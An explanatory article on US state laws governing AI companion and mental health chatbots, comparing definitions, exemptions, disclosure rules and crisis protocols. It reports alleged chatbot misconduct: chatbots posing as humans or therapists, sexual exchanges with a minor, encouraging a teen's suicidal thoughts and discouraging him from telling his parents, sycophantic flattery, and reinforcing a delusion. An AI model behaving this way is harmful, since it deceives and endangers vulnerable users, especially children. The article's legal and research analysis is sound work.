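# Laws on AI Companions and AI Mental Health Chatbots

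## What these chatbots are and how the first laws came about

Since 2025, US states and several national governments have passed laws on chatbots that people use as friends or partners, and on chatbots that offer help with mental health problems. The US laws on companion chatbots require the operator, meaning the company that makes the chatbot available to users, to tell people that they are talking to an AI. The operator must also have a procedure for detecting signs of suicide or self-harm and directing the user to help. Most of these laws add protections for children. Separate laws limit AI therapy. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted twelve state companion laws as of 1 September 2026, nine of which take effect only in 2027.

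### Three products and one kind of model

A companion app offers a relationship with an AI character. On Character.AI, which opened to the public in September 2022, users write their own characters or talk to ones that other users have published, many of them borrowed from fiction or modelled on celebrities. Replika, an older app, gives each user a companion of their own. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) puts each app's active users in the millions. A mental health app offers exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (a talking therapy that works on habits of thought), mood tracking, and conversation about how the user is coping. Its makers usually present it as self-help, not as a replacement for a therapist. People use general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for homework, code and recipes, and also talk to them about their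 troubles.

All three kinds of chatbot can run on the same large language model, a program that takes in text and produces a plausible continuation. Much of the difference comes from written instructions that the operator gives the model before the user's first message, and which the user normally never sees. These instructions can make the model act as a devoted girlfriend, a coach who asks about sleep, or a polite assistant. A small company can rent a model from a large developer and write only the instructions. Users can get much the same effect by asking a general-purpose assistant to play a role.

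Companies also combine companions with general-purpose chatbots. Knox and colleagues point to xAI, which put a flirtatious, sexually explicit character inside its general-purpose Grok app when the iPhone version was reportedly rated for ages 12 and up. They define an AI companion by what it does for the user, regardless of what its designer intended. This definition works for research but is awkward for a statute, because an operator has to know in advance whether the law covers its product. Legislatures have defined the covered products in several ways.

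Chatbots feel like company mainly because of memory, a persona and training on user approval. A language model retains nothing from one conversation to the next, so the operator stores notes or transcripts and feeds them back in, which lets the chatbot ask how yesterday's exam went. The persona is a written description of a name, a temperament and a history that the model reads before each reply. In training on user approval, people rate replies or choose the better of two, and the developer adjusts the model towards what they liked. Since people often like agreement, this can produce sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and go along with them even when they are wrong or unwell. Some developers have aimed directly at engagement, and Knox and colleagues give XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with millions of users, as an explicit case.

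### The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024, and his is one of the two deaths that legislators cite most. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI and had become attached to one based on a figure from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October 2024. She alleged that its chatbots had posed as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover, and that the character had urged her son to come home to it in their last exchange.

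Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who lived in California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and over some months came to confide in it. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and dissuaded him from telling them. OpenAI denies responsibility.

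Google and Character.AI settled suits in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026), and the Raine case is still open. The public therefore knows about both deaths largely from the families' complaints and the chat logs quoted in them. A law written for companion apps would clearly cover the product Setzer used but could easily miss the one Raine used.

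### How many people use chatbots this way

In February 2026, 10% of US adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). The center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that 20% of adults under 30 used chatbots for support and 7% for companionship, compared with 2% and 1% of those aged 65 and over.

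A much larger figure comes from the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University, which found in May 2026 that 27% of internet-using adults had used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. The center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) includes romantic chat, relief from loneliness, role-play, personal advice and amusement among these purposes, so someone who asks ChatGPT for jokes could count. A third of the 27%, or roughly 9% of internet-using adults, consider their AI a friend.

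The figures for young people spread even wider:

- 12% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for emotional support or advice by autumn 2025, and 16% for casual conversation, in Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026).
- 19.2% of those aged 12 to 21 had turned to chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, in a November 2025 survey described in RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026).
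- 37% of AI users aged 9 to 17 had discussed feelings or personal problems with an AI by March 2026, in Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). That is about 32% of all children in the age group.
- Nearly two-thirds of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 used chatbots both for schoolwork and either as companions or when distressed, in a survey by the Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, which OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reported.

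The last figure is the weakest guide to the country as a whole, because the students came from 21 schools and districts already enrolled in the charity's own programmes, according to The Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The often-repeated claim that almost three in four teenagers have used AI companions also needs caution, because it includes anyone who had ever tried one. It comes from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, a release on its 2025 survey. In the same survey, 33% used companions for social interaction and relationships, and 12% for emotional or mental health support, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*. Together, these figures seem to suggest that between one in eight and one in three American teenagers use AI in these ways.

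RAND's survey is the most useful for legislators because its results can be compared with those of a similar survey its researchers ran a year earlier, when 13.1% had asked a chatbot for advice. The new figure is about level with the 19.8% of young people who reported counselling from a mental health professional. Of those who had asked a chatbot, 63% had told nobody, and 92% found the advice somewhat or very helpful. The researchers warn that the helpfulness ratings may reflect the chatbots' flattery more than the quality of their advice.

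Outside the United States, a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33% had used AI as a companion, according to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026). These users were lonelier on average, but Gallup's researchers could not say whether loneliness leads people to chatbots or the chatbots add to it. The American surveys that found similar links do not answer this question either.

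### Seven failure modes

Knox and colleagues catalogue eighteen potentially harmful traits of AI companions, and say openly that most of the causal links they draw are hypotheses. The complaints, official warnings and statutes turn on a shorter list of failure modes, particular ways in which a chatbot harms a user:

1. The user takes the machine for a person. Some users are wrong about the facts. Others know the facts and bond anyway, like the Replika user, quoted by Knox and colleagues, who called the companion "a program" and still fretted over what would become of it if they could no longer log in.
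2. The chatbot mishandles a crisis. Someone writes that they want to die, and the reply misses the meaning, stays in character, or supplies information that makes an attempt easier.
3. It behaves sexually or manipulatively towards a child. Meta's internal rules at one point explicitly allowed "romantic or sensual" exchanges with children, as Knox and colleagues note from press reports. Manipulation includes pleading with a child not to log off, or discouraging the child from going to an adult for help.
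4. It claims professional competence that it does not have, for instance by telling a user that it is a licensed therapist.
5. The user becomes dependent, relying on the chatbot in a way that is hard to cut back or that crowds out other people and proper care.
6. It reinforces a delusion. In August 2025 a 56-year-old man in Connecticut killed his mother and then himself; ChatGPT had apparently agreed with him that his fears about her were justified.
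7. Its safeguards weaken in long conversations. A model that answers a first suicidal message with a hotline number may answer differently hundreds of messages later, a problem that OpenAI acknowledged in ChatGPT in August 2025.

A single case can involve several of these harms. Garcia's complaint covers a machine posing as a person, a false therapist and sexual conduct towards a child. Some harms are also easier to regulate than others. A false claim to hold a licence appears in one message, which an investigator can print out, while dependence and delusion can build up over weeks without any single reply looking wrong.

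### From five states to a wave

Utah's governor signed the first of these laws, HB 452 on mental health chatbots, in March 2025, and it took effect that May. New York put its companion rules into a budget bill, S 3008C, which became law in May 2025 and took effect in November. Nevada (AB 406, signed in June and in force from July) and Illinois (HB 1806, signed in August with immediate effect) chose to restrict AI therapy. California's SB 243, a companion law that Megan Garcia had campaigned for, was signed in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Four of these five laws had been signed before the Raines sued. State attorneys general also put pressure on technology companies. Bloomberg Government reported that their national association wrote to companies in the summer of 2025 about "predatory" AI products aimed at children, and again in December about outputs that encourage delusions.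 The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, was tracking about 70 chatbot bills in early February 2026, and by November its *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) put the year's total at nearly 126 bills in 37 states. Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington all enacted companion laws in 2026. Hawaii's is already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The sponsors came from both parties, including Republicans in Georgia and Nebraska and Democrats in Colorado and Washington. Arizona's legislature also passed a bill, but Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed it.

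Published counts of the states with such laws range from eleven to fifteen, mostly because the counts include different things. Eichen and Leong (2026) counted eleven in *Chatbot laws* in June 2026, when Hawaii's bill was awaiting signature. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives twelve for the first half of the year but names only eleven, including California and New York, whose laws date from 2025. Tobey and colleagues reach twelve by adding Hawaii. They separately count at least eight states with laws solely on mental health chatbots: Delaware, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Utah and Vermont.

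The figure of fifteen comes from the late-August edition of the Future of Privacy Forum's tracker, in which Gluck and Fryc (2026) listed sixteen enacted laws in fifteen states. They included any statute that explicitly defines or targets any type of chatbot. Their list therefore includes Utah, New Hampshire and a Maine law that only requires disclosure, and it counts New York twice. It omits Nevada and Illinois, probably because their laws regulate the use of AI in therapy more than chatbots themselves. The two tallies by Tobey and colleagues, with Rhode Island counted once, give a total of nineteen states that had a companion law or a mental health chatbot law by 1 September 2026. Adding New Hampshire brings the number of states with some kind of chatbot law to twenty. More bills were pending in California and New York at that time.

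## Which chatbots the laws cover

Two of the bills pending at the start of September 2026 have since become law, and they differ in scope. California's Adam's Law (SB 1119, signed on 10 September) kept the state's 2025 definition of a companion chatbot but added many more duties. New York's S 9051-B, signed on 28 October, covers almost any chatbot that generates its own answers. The same product can be covered by one state's law but not another's, sometimes because of a single word in the law.

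### How the definitions differ

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, regardless of the operator's purpose. The chatbot must be an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by being able to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) concludes that a chatbot qualifies if it can recall past conversations and can meet social needs when a user prompts it to, which probably covers some general-purpose assistants.

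It is now hard to argue that the legislature meant to leave ChatGPT out of SB 243, although Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* points out that the bill's sponsors presented it as a law about children and AI companions. Adam's Law adopts SB 243's definition by cross-reference, according to the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). That law is named after Adam Raine, who died "after coaching by ChatGPT", according to the office of Senator Padilla, who wrote both laws.

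New York's 2025 companion law covers chatbots with certain design features. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) defines an "AI companion" as a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by remembering earlier sessions to personalise the conversation, asking "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions", and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The definition joins these conditions with "and", so the law does not cover a chatbot that lacks any one of them. An assistant could remember everything and discuss a break-up for hours, but it would not be covered if it asked about feelings only when the user raised them. An operator could presumably avoid the law by switching off the unprompted questions.

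The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". The new law also covers everything that meets the 2025 description of a companion, without the exemptions that came with that description. The bill text gives an effective date of 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a blog post based on the bill text, mentions a news report with a later date, 1 June 2027. The post also reports no ruling or regulation that settles whether general-purpose assistants are covered, although the wording suggests they are.

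Tobey and colleagues group Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska together because each state's law covers a bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", with no mention of social needs or relationships. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), signed on 29 May 2026 with duties from 1 January 2027, applies to a system that is open to the general public and "primarily simulates human conversation". The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026), signed on 14 April 2026 and operative from 1 July 2027, has nearly the same wording.

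The word "primarily" is the weak point here, because a company could say that ChatGPT primarily answers questions and that the conversation is only the means. Colorado's attorney general filed the Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) on 11 August 2026. Their definitions cover "accessible to the general public", which includes free products, subscriptions and anything behind a paywall, but not "primarily".

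Utah's HB 452 covers only mental health chatbots. The chatbot must use generative AI to hold conversations like the confidential ones a person would have with a licensed therapist. In addition, either the supplier must present it as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or "a reasonable person would believe" that it can. Because of this reasonable-person test, a disclaimer in the terms of service does not exempt a supplier whose product gives a different impression. The definition excludes tools that only play scripted material, such as guided meditations.

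### The exemptions

Of the twelve companion laws counted by Tobey and colleagues, only Hawaii's has no exceptions for business uses or narrow functions. Elsewhere, the lists of exceptions have tended to grow. An earlier version of SB 243 exempted only customer service bots, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law also exempts bots for business operations, productivity, internal research and technical assistance, as well as some game characters and voice devices. The Colorado General Assembly's bill *Concerning Requirements for an Operator of a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026) had eleven exclusions when it cleared its main House debate in April. A Senate committee added a twelfth, and the Senate amended the bill again on the floor three days later.

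**Customer service.** California exempts a bot "used only for customer service", and New York's 2025 law and Nebraska's law have similar exemptions that use the word "solely". Colorado's House text is looser and exempts software "primarily designed" for shopping, orders, returns and support. New York's 2026 law is much stricter, because the bot must also be "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". Many customer service bots run on general-purpose models, so users can sometimes get them to do unrelated things, such as write a poem. Read literally, the 2026 law does not exempt a bot that can do this.

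**Video games.** California exempts a game character that discusses only the game and "cannot discuss topics related to mental health, self-harm, sexually explicit conduct". Colorado's exemption requires only that the dialogue stay on the game. Neither of New York's laws exempts games. Under the state's 2026 law, a villager in a fantasy game whose lines come from a generative model appears to be a covered AI companion, even if it discusses only the game. The features that the law bars for children include any output suggesting that the chatbot is a human character, and such a villager is designed to produce that output.

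**Voice assistants.** Nebraska unconditionally exempts voice-activated assistants for consumer devices. California exempts stand-alone speakers only if they neither sustain a relationship nor produce output "likely to elicit emotional responses in the user". Colorado's House text exempted an assistant only if it could not produce sexually explicit material or "maintain" a dialogue about suicide. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* replaced "maintain" with "encourage". This change is sensible because a speaker that answers a suicidal remark with a hotline number and a follow-up question is arguably maintaining a dialogue. California's game exemption still has this problem, since it gives a studio that wants to keep the exemption a reason to make its characters ignore a child who mentions self-harm.

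Nebraska, Colorado and both New York laws exempt systems that a business uses internally. Colorado's draft rules confirm that a staff-only chatbot behind a company login is not open to the general public. Adam's Law has a similar exclusion for employers.

**Education.** Adam's Law exempts colleges, but not schools, that offer a chatbot exclusively for educational settings. Colorado's House exempted a "narrowly tailored" educational tool. The Senate committee struck "narrowly tailored" but kept the condition that the tool must not be designed to simulate emotional companionship. Nebraska has no education exemption, although a maths tutor might pass as a product limited to a "narrow and discrete topic". Colorado has the same phrase, and FPF (2026), the think tank behind the chatbot tracker, asked the attorney general in July to clarify it. The phrase presumably covers an algebra tutor but probably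 not a general homework tool. The Colorado Department of Law (2026) says its draft rules are meant to clarify the exemptions.

**Features inside other apps.** Nebraska's law exempts a feature of a larger app when the app is not itself a conversational AI service, which may be the law's largest gap. A companion character inside a social network seems to be exempt, but a flirtatious character inside Grok is not, because Grok is itself a chatbot. Colorado's Senate committee wrote a similar exemption that does not cover social media features or anything designed to simulate emotional companionship. Idaho's law (in force from 1 July 2027) closely follows Nebraska's model, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), so it may have the same gap.

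### Which company is the operator

When one company builds the model and another sells the chatbot, Nebraska's law puts the duties on whoever makes the service available to the public. It creates no liability for a model's developer when a third party's chatbot breaks the rules. Colorado's Senate committee defined an operator as anyone who develops a service and makes it publicly available, or who offers one to a consumer. The draft rules would expand "makes publicly available" to include sale or licensing to a third party, so the developer of a finished chatbot and the retailer that licenses it could both be operators. New York's definitions include affiliates, subsidiaries and beneficial owners. Colorado's House text and Nebraska's law both exclude app stores and search engines that only provide access.

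### Five products in four states

Applied to five products, the definitions give the results below. "Likely" and "probably" mark the cases where a court could reasonably disagree.

| Product | California | Colorado | New York, 2025 law | New York, 2026 law | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | Covered: it can sustain a relationship | Covered: it simulates human conversation | Covered if it asks about feelings unprompted | Covered: it gives ongoing, adaptive answers | Probably not, unless presented as help with a mental health condition |
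| ChatGPT | Likely covered: it can remember users and meet social needs on request | Likely covered, depending on "primarily" | Probably not: its design does not centre on a simulated relationship | Likely covered: it answers on any topic, so the exemptions do not fit | Probably not: OpenAI does not present it as therapy, though some users may see it that way |
| Shop's service bot | Exempt if used only for customer service | Exempt as shopping assistance | Exempt if used solely for customer service | Exempt only if it cannot leave its topic | Not covered |
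| Game character run by a generative model | Exempt if it keeps to the game and cannot discuss the barred subjects | Exempt if its dialogue keeps to the game | Covered only if it meets all three conditions | Likely covered: there is no game exemption | Not covered |
| AI toy that remembers the child | Likely covered: a lasting relationship defeats the voice-device exemption | Likely covered, unless it counts as a voice assistant | Covered if it also asks about feelings unprompted | Covered: the law includes interfaces that use sound | Not covered |

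ChatGPT's coverage is the least certain in the table, though some observers saw no doubt about it in California. On the day the governor signed SB 243, *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* (Rowe, 2025) listed OpenAI with Character.AI and Replika among the companies bound by the law.

None of the definitions mentions toys, so whether they cover a talking bear depends on wording written for apps and speakers. Gluck and Fryc report that by late August 2026, New York's legislature had passed a separate bill on toys, S 9408, and one chamber of California's legislature had passed another, SB 867.

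### Narrow or broad scope

The argument for a broad definition is based on how people use chatbots. When Colorado's bill was introduced, Healthier Colorado's *Bipartisan Legislation Introduced to Protect Coloradans in the Age of AI Adoption* (2026) argued that people were adopting AI for work and education "and increasingly, for companionship and emotional support". The survey figures support this, as does the Raine case, in which the chatbot use began with schoolwork. A law limited to products sold as companions would also let an operator avoid coverage by changing its marketing but not its product.

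NetChoice (2026), a trade association whose members include companies that the Colorado law will regulate, took the opposite position. In July it asked the attorney general for rules that exclude general-purpose productivity tools, customer service functions and coding assistants, arguing that the law is really aimed at "companion-style conversational services marketed to consumers". Orrick warns that businesses that license a chatbot for customers, patients or employees may know little about what it can do and have little control over it, yet face lawsuits when it breaks a rule.

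NetChoice has a strong case for excluding service bots and coding assistants. Neither of the deaths that legislators cite most involved such a product, and California and Colorado already exempt most of these products. Its case for excluding general-purpose tools is weak, because that exclusion could remove ChatGPT from the Colorado law, and with it the kind of use that the bill's supporters had in mind. NetChoice's request also suggests that the current wording may well cover ChatGPT.

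The burden a broad definition creates depends on the duties attached to it. In Nebraska, an operator covered by accident has to tell some users that they are talking to an AI, refer suicidal users to a hotline and add some safeguards for children's accounts. A large company can do that cheaply, and a small one can probably manage it. The industry's complaint has real force against New York's 2026 law, which combines the widest definition with some of the heaviest restrictions. Unless the operator has established that a user is an adult, its chatbot may not offer personal opinions or use anything about the user's health or personal life that it learned more than twelve hours earlier. Those limits address the central harm of romantic companions, but they would also stop a reading tutor from giving an opinion of a novel or remembering that the student has dyslexia.

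## Telling users that they are talking to a machine

All twelve companion laws surveyed by Tobey and colleagues require a notice to the user that the chatbot is an AI and not a human. The laws differ on who must see the notice, how often it must appear, and whether the chatbot may contradict it.

### What the statutes require

New York's 2025 law requires notice for every user. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires a "clear and conspicuous notification" at the beginning of any interaction, though not more than once a day, and "at least every three hours for continuing AI companion interactions". The notice must state, aloud or in writing, that the user "is not communicating with a human". An earlier bill, the New York State Assembly's *A. 6767* (2025), would also have required the notice to say that the companion was "unable to feel human emotion". The enacted section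 does not include that statement, although Higley (2026) attributes it to the law in *Ask the expert*, an interview published by Michigan State University.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a notice to adults only if "a reasonable person interacting with a companion chatbot would be misled" into thinking that it was human. The notice must indicate that the chatbot is "artificially generated and not human", but the law does not specify when it must be given. An earlier version was much closer to New York's law and required a notice to everyone at the start and every three hours, according to the analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the final text, a company whose app plainly sells AI companions may never have to notify the adults who sign up. Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law* (2025) points out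 that the law does not explain how to apply the reasonable-person test, and suggests that companies may want to give the notice anyway because users can sue.

The rules for children are stricter. When a California operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI. It must also remind the child, at least every three hours during a continuing interaction, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The operator must provide this reminder "by default", so the user can presumably turn it off. Oregon's SB 1546, signed on 31 March 2026 and in force from 1 January 2027, requires a similar reminder.

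Washington's HB 2225 (Washington State Legislature, *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225*, 2026) was signed on 24 March 2026 and takes effect on the same day as Oregon's law. It requires a notice to all users, whether or not anyone could be misled, at the beginning of the interaction and "at least every three hours during continued interaction". For known minors, and on chatbots directed to minors, the interval is one hour "during continuous interaction", and the law does not require the notice to suggest a break. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, expects some operators may show everyone the hourly notice to avoid running two timers.

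From July 2027, operators in Nebraska can show minors either a label that stays on the screen or a notice at the start and every three hours in a long session, according to PolicyRisk's *Nebraska LB525*. The permanent label is simpler because it avoids disputes about when a session begins or ends.

Washington also requires operators to take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, "including when asked", and from producing anything else that conflicts with the notice. A notice does little good if the chatbot contradicts it. Tobey and colleagues note that several other states have such a rule only for minors. Washington's law has no exception for role-play that the user requested, which could be awkward for fiction. An adult who asks for a detective story, for example, may want a detective who claims to be a man from Chicago.

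### Six conversations of 40 minutes

Suppose someone talks to a companion six times a day for 40 minutes each time, or four hours in total. If the clock for a three-hour reminder restarts after each pause, the reminder never appears, because no single conversation lasts three hours. If the clock counts total use, the first four conversations add up to 160 minutes, and the reminder is due 20 minutes into the fifth. The table assumes that the count restarts each day and that each conversation is a separate interaction.

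| Law and user | If only continuous use counts | If total use counts |
|---|---|---|
| New York, any user | One notice, in the first conversation | Two: one in the first conversation, one 20 minutes into the fifth |
| California, adult, where a reasonable person would not be misled | None | None |
| California, known minor | Disclosure that the chatbot is an AI, but no break reminder | The same disclosure, plus a break reminder 20 minutes into the fifth conversation |
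| Washington, adult or known minor | Six, one at the start of each conversation | Six: the opening notices are never more than 40 minutes of use apart |

An earlier version of Washington's bill, *SHB 2225*, expressly required another notice whenever the user began a new session. The final law does not, so an operator could argue that the whole day is one interaction and needs only one opening notice. But an operator who argued this would have trouble also arguing that each pause restarts the three-hour clock.

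Law firms tend to assume that only continuous use counts toward the reminder interval. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* describes New York's reminders as applying "during extended sessions", and Mondaq's *Washington State Enacts First of Its Kind Chatbot Disclosure Law* describes Washington's interval for adults as three hours of continuous interaction. Neither reading binds a court, and a court might give different meanings to "continued", which Washington's law uses for adults, and "continuous", which it uses for minors. Oregon's phrase, "every three hours of interaction", is easier to read as total use than the wording of the other laws. Gluck notes that California's law leaves unclear how long a user must pause before the count restarts.

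The continuous reading probably misses many of the people whom the reminders are meant to help, because a timer that restarts at every pause cannot detect someone who keeps coming back. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, participants who felt dependent on chatbots reported using them several times a day. Frequency of use and changes in use over time seemed to be better signs of dependence than session length. These are self-reports, and the study also found that existing measures of AI dependence did not match participants' own accounts very well.

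### What users already know

The most direct test of an AI label comes from political persuasion. In July 2026 Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults exchange two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot was the same for everyone, and only the disclosure varied:

- 509 people saw no label.
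- 494 saw a card marked "AI-generated" before the chat and a banner throughout it.
- 497 saw the same label and also read the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its aim of persuading them.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with one. The label made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found it. Of those shown the label, 97.8% recalled it afterwards, so they had not overlooked it. It probably made little difference because people already knew what it disclosed. In every group, including the one without a label, 98–99% knew that they had been talking to an AI.

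People who read the instructions moved by only 6.3 points, about half as much, and rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative. A companion app could give a comparable notice, for example that its designers had instructed the character to keep the user talking, but the New York, California and Washington laws do not require one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that the effect may fade as people get used to the notice, and that the notice's accuracy depends on the honesty of the company that writes it.

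The participants were all adults, and talking about tax or housing policy with an unfamiliar chatbot for a few minutes is a poor model of a relationship that lasts for months. But people who use chatbots for company, like the Replika user quoted by Knox and colleagues, also seem to know that they are talking to a machine. Users in *She’s Like a Person but Better* (2025) valued chatbots partly for benefits that they could not get from human relationships. Participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) did not think that the AI cared about them or shared their feelings, but its apparent understanding affected how much they confided in it and trusted it.

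In the experiment *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people said whether they would rather tell an AI or a human about an emotional experience, then talked for five minutes with either the listener they had chosen or the other one. The AI's support was better only for people who had chosen it, but talking to it changed preferences even among people who had chosen a human.

Being aware of a habit does not necessarily help people stop either. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) quotes a teenager who had 89 hours of screen time in one week. Another wrote, "I know I should stop, but I just can't". Teenagers who post about overuse are not typical users, but break reminders are meant for them, and they already know they use the chatbots too much.

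The best reason to think that reminders might work comes from a randomised trial of Replika, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025). *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises the trial, which assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion or to play word games every day for 21 days. Overall, the companion had no effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships, and four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. However, people who wanted social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human-like, and people who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with others. A reminder might weaken those effects by making the chatbot seem less human-like. This is a guess, because the trial did not vary how human the chatbot seemed, and a user can know that a chatbot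 is software and still feel that it has a mind.

None of these studies tested the reminders that the laws require, and no published trial seems to have done so. The reminders' effect on attachment and time spent is therefore unknown.

### The argument that reminders can hurt

Linnea Laestadius, of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, of Michigan State University, think that the reminders could do harm. They made the argument in an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026, which UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises. They begin from the evidence that people in relationships with chatbots already know that their companions are not human and become attached anyway. They then describe three ways in which a reminder might backfire:

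- People may confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so will not judge them or gossip. Confiding deepens attachment, so a reminder could strengthen the bond that it is meant to loosen.
- Some users get real comfort from a companion and are sad that it is artificial. A reminder could make a lonely person feel lonelier.
- A user in despair may come to see death as a way to join the chatbot in its own reality. The researchers point to the final message of a young person who died by suicide, which appeared to express this wish.

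The second of these risks seems the most plausible. The first partly conflicts with the researchers' own premise, because a reminder that tells users nothing new gives them no new reason to confide. Reminding them at a sensitive moment that they are talking to a machine could still have this effect, but nobody seems to have shown that it does. The third risk would be by far the most serious, but it has the least support. A message about joining a chatbot does not show that a reminder prompted the wish. In her interview with Higley, Campos-Castillo says that two teenagers who died had both written in their notebooks about "shifting" to another reality, an idea from an online community. She says it is unclear whether that interest led to risky chatbot use or whether outside stress and mental health struggles drove both.

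No one seems to have published a reply to the paper. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results are somewhat reassuring because their label did not make people feel colder towards the chatbot, but they did not study isolated people who depended on it. There is also a case for some disclosure to vulnerable users. The review *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* warns that people with mental illness may not understand a chatbot's limits, such as its inability to care for them in a crisis. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders can be useful in some contexts, and they want research on when to send them.

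This is mainly an argument against reminders on a fixed timer. A notice at the start of a conversation is less likely to come at a bad moment, while a three-hour timer can go off just after a user has written about wanting to die. The reminder provisions in New York, California and Washington make no exception for such cases.

### Which harms a notice can reach

Disclosure addresses one problem well, users' mistaken beliefs about what they are talking to. Megan Garcia alleges that a Character.AI chatbot posed as a real person, and a clear notice, backed by a rule like Washington's, is an easy remedy for that. A notice may also help a little when a chatbot poses as a therapist, although several states ban such claims outright.

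Disclosure does much less for users who believe that the machine is conscious, since someone can accept that a chatbot is not human and still think that it is conscious. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 reports of harm, of which 57 (30.8%) described a belief that the AI was conscious. The share was 16.8% among people reporting on themselves and 45.6% among those reporting on someone else. People chose to send in these reports, so the figures do not show how common the belief is among users in general. The sentence that New York left out, about being unable to feel human emotion, would have challenged this belief more directly, but it would also have been more likely to cause the distress that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear. For minors, Washington's law restricts some of the simulated feelings, such as distress or loneliness when the user tries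 to end a conversation.

A notice that the user is talking to a machine does not make the chatbot respond properly to a suicidal message or stop it from talking with a child about sex. The replies that Adam Raine's parents complain of would have been just as dangerous with such a notice.

Break reminders could help with dependence, and with the long conversations in which delusions grow and safeguards weaken. But users can ignore the reminders. Even taking a break may not help much, because many chatbots let users resume an old conversation with its earlier messages intact. The model may then be working from hundreds of messages, even though the reminder's timer has only just started.

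## Detecting suicidal users and referring them to help

All twelve companion laws require a crisis protocol for detecting when a user may be suicidal and directing them to help. Tobey and colleagues note that the laws usually make the protocol a condition of offering the chatbot in the state. The table compares the laws that differ most. Adam's Law adds duties towards children to California's existing protocol.

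| Law | Signed; in force | Detection | If the user continues | Publication and reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 law | May 2025; November 2025 | "Reasonable efforts" | No specific rule | None in the protocol section |
| California, SB 243 | October 2025; 1 January 2026 | Evidence-based measurement | No specific rule | Protocol online; yearly report to the state from 1 July 2027 |
| Hawaii, SB 3001 | 14 July 2026; same day | Evidence-based measurement | No specific rule | Yearly report to the state from 1 January 2028 |
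| Oregon, SB 1546 | 31 March 2026; 1 January 2027 | Evidence-based detection | Further intervention based on clinical best practices | Protocol and yearly count online |
| Colorado, HB 26-1263 | 29 May 2026; 1 January 2027 | Protocol for messages about suicide or self-harm | Escalation | Yearly report to the attorney general |
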